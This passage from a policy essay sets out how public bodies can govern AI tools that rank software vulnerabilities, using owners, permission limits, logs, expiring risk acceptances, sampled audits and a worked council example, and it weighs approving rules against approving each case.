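A workable procedure starts with a named owner for each system. The owner should be the person who runs the service that depends on the system, because that person knows how an outage or a leak would affect the public. The record should give the owner's name and job title, and name a deputy to cover holidays. If the post falls vacant, responsibility should pass automatically to the owner's manager, so that alerts do not go to someone who has left.

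The body then writes down **what the tool may do**. For example, it might let the tool rank all findings and update web browsers on office laptops, but not restart the payments server or defer a finding on a system that holds children's records. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI to search their own code give it only the access it needs, run it from an account with minimal permissions and, ideally, confine it to a test environment. A ranking tool needs similar limits. If the tool must not restart the payments server, its account should lack permission to do so, because a written ban alone will not stop a faulty program.

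For each important decision, a log should hold the inputs, the tool's version, its recommendation and the reason given. Software can record all of these automatically. The log should also show how long the reviewer spent and how many other findings were waiting. The law may require American agencies to keep such logs. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers AI inputs, outputs and audit trails, and confirms that agencies may destroy AI-related federal records only under an approved schedule.

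The owner also needs **the power and money to overrule the tool**. OMB tells agencies to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept AI risks, which speeds up decisions. But an official too junior to take a service offline or find £20,000 for weekend work can only sign what the tool recommends. Making that person the owner would create a moral crumple zone in advance, because they would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. If the owner asks for money and a finance director refuses, the record should show the refusal and name the director.

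**Every risk acceptance should expire**, and end early if the facts change, for instance if CISA lists the flaw. A second renewal should require a more senior signature, because a repeatedly delayed repair usually needs a funding decision. OMB's rules for waiving its requirements for high-impact AI are a good model. Only an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the officer must certify every year that it remains valid and report new waivers to OMB within 30 days.

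Somebody should also regularly check **a random sample of the deferred findings**.

Finally, the procedure needs **an independent audit** by somebody who neither reports to the owner nor sells the tool. The auditor could pick 20 old decisions and check whether the log matches what the machines were running at the time. The sample should include decisions that look bad in the records. Two of the New South Wales agencies told auditors that they had validated evidence only for requirements they had rated "compliant", so nobody had checked how far they had met the others. In the United States, the yearly evaluation by an agency's inspector general could include this work.

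### One decision, from recommendation to repair

Suppose a council's scanner finds a flaw in the database software behind its social-care case system. The people, figures and dates are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and owner | Social-care case system. Ruth Allen, director of children's services |
| Tool | Supplier's ranking model, version 4.2, run on 2 March |
| Inputs | CVSS 6.5, EPSS 2%, not in the KEV catalogue, not reachable from outside |
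| Recommendation | Wait for the September upgrade |
| Tool's reason | Attack unlikely, and no access from the internet |
| Reviewer's check | Tom Birch, 25 minutes, 60 other findings waiting. A contractor's remote-support link reaches the server |
| Decision | Overrule the tool. Patch by 1 April, after the supplier of the case system has tested the patch |
| Protection until then | Support link switched off |
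| Cost | £4,000 from the owner's security reserve, and one Sunday without the system |
| Risk acceptance | Expires 1 April, or earlier if CISA lists the flaw or anybody restores the link |
| Signed | Ruth Allen, 3 March |

The tool's output was defensible given its input. The mistake was in the council's network records, which omitted the contractor's link. Birch should correct those records and check whether the same mistake affected other servers. A different model would not have helped, because it would have received the same wrong input.

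On 20 March CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. The council does not have to follow CISA's deadlines, but Allen's acceptance of the risk ends that day under its own terms, and software alerts her. The supplier has not finished testing the patch. She can install it anyway, take the system offline, or sign a new acceptance that relies on the link staying off. She decides to install the patch on Saturday, with a fresh backup ready and a paper process for on-call social workers. Birch searches the server's logs for signs of an intruder, since somebody could have used the link before 2 March.

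If the patch breaks the connection to the payments system, councillors can see that Allen knew this might happen and why she went ahead. If an attacker turns out to have entered in February, councillors can see that the council's records were wrong before the tool produced any ranking. The record would be as useful to Allen's critics as to her, and an investigator might still conclude that she should have patched on 3 March.

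The 25 minutes Birch spent would be too long for most findings. A council can save time by writing one record for a group of findings, such as the same browser flaw on 4,000 identical laptops, and reserving the full record for systems where a mistake would do serious harm.

### How much can people check?

If a federal agency has 2,000 urgent findings and an analyst spends five minutes on each, the work takes

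$$2{,}000\times 5 = 10{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 167 \text{ hours}.$$

Checking 2,000 findings at five minutes each would take one person about 21 eight-hour days. To meet a three-day deadline, the agency would need seven analysts working on nothing else, and the three days could include a weekend. Five minutes is enough to confirm that a machine exists and is exposed, but not to test whether an attack works. If the findings came from 150 combinations of flaw and machine type, checking each combination once would take only 12.5 hours, although analysts could then miss a server with an unusual connection.

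Checking every deferred finding would take too long. At five minutes each, an agency with 120,000 of them would need 10,000 hours, or roughly six years of one person's work. Checking a random sample of 300 would take 25 hours. If 1% of the deferred findings were deferred by mistake, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is $1-0.99^{300}$, or 95%.

Many findings may have been wrongly deferred even if a sample contains no mistakes. If 1% of the 120,000 findings were wrongly deferred, a sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of missing all 1,200 mistakes. If 0.1% were wrongly deferred, there would be 120 mistakes, and the same sample would have only a 26% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 checks, or 250 hours. Reviewers also have to recognise the mistakes they examine, and if they spot only half of them, the chance of finding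 at least one in 3,000 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

Sampling is therefore better at revealing a widespread fault in a ranking than at finding a single flaw that will cause a breach. When staff find a mistake in a sample, they should look for its cause and then for every other finding with the same cause. An agency can draw part of the sample from its most important systems, where a missed flaw would do the most harm. It should report those results separately, because they are a poor guide to the error rate elsewhere.

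New South Wales uses AI to examine photographs of drivers for seatbelt offences, in a project that the state's auditors praised. At least three people review each suspected offence before the driver gets a penalty, but no human ever sees most of the images, and the system promptly and permanently deletes those that show no offence. This design is sensible for protecting drivers from false accusations and needless surveillance, but it would be a bad one for vulnerabilities, because the worst mistakes are among the findings that the tool has dismissed. A public body has to keep those findings so that somebody can check them later.

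### Approve the rule, or approve each case?

Under advance approval, an official approves a rule such as "install browser updates on office laptops within 24 hours", and software then acts within it. The main argument for this is speed. In the BeyondTrust case, attackers began using the flaw within four days of disclosure, so a queue that takes one analyst 21 working days offers little protection. An official can also examine one rule carefully, test it on last year's findings and ask who would suffer if it went wrong, which nobody could do for each of 2,000 findings in three days. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many approvals of individual findings would mean little anyway.

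OMB accepts a version of this argument. It gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, when waiting for human approval would be impractical. Agencies must still decide who oversees such a mechanism and who is accountable for it.

Those who want a person to approve each important repair or deferral can cite Allen's case system, where someone who knew the building caught the contractor's link and no rule based on the recorded inputs would have. Staff may also know that benefits go out on Thursday, or that a ward is using an old scanner because the new one is broken. A rule approved in January cannot account for what happens in June, and if it is wrong, the software will repeat the mistake on every machine before anybody notices. Individual approval is also arguably fairer to the public, because someone whose records leaked can ask Allen why she waited,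 and an official who never considered the case can give only the poor answer that the rule allowed it.

Suppose that one in 500 of the 2,000 urgent repairs would cause an outage, and that a reviewer would prevent half of these (both rates are invented). The two approaches would then compare as follows:

| | Rule approved in advance | Person approves each repair |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Overnight | Three days with seven analysts, 21 working days with one |
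| Outages | Four, perhaps all on the same night | Two, probably on different days |
| Staff time | Testing the rule and checking samples | 167 hours |
| Who answers | The official who approved the rule, if the tool stayed within it | The person who approved the repair, if they had time to check it |

Whether preventing two outages justifies 167 hours and a longer wait depends on which machines are affected. Staff who lose their laptops for a morning can borrow spare ones, but preventing an outage in an ambulance control room could easily justify the delay. A body can also reduce the risk of automatic repairs by trying each patch on 50 machines first and waiting a day, which slows repairs far less than reviewing every finding.

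Both approaches leave blame less clear than their supporters suggest. The person who signed off a case can be identified, but may have had less than a minute to review it. When an official approves a rule instead, it is clear who chose the policy, but a failure may come from a wrong exposure record that somebody else maintains, or from a supplier's update that changed how the tool behaves. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce such updates, and the official should approve the rule again after any major one.

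Requiring human approval delays a repair, but approving a deferral takes only staff time, because the flaw was going to stay open anyway. Since reviewers are scarce, it is probably best to let software make routine, reversible repairs under approved rules, and to have people decide on deferrals for important systems and on repairs that could interrupt an essential service. Other deferrals can follow a rule, which staff can test by checking a sample of them.

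Many organisations may scrutinise urgent repairs more closely than deferrals, because leaving a finding at the bottom of a list does not look like a decision. To correct this, the official who approves a rule for deferring repairs should sign it as a risk acceptance, with an expiry date and an estimate of how many findings it will leave open. A large estimate, such as 120,000, is likely to prompt the official to ask what those findings include.
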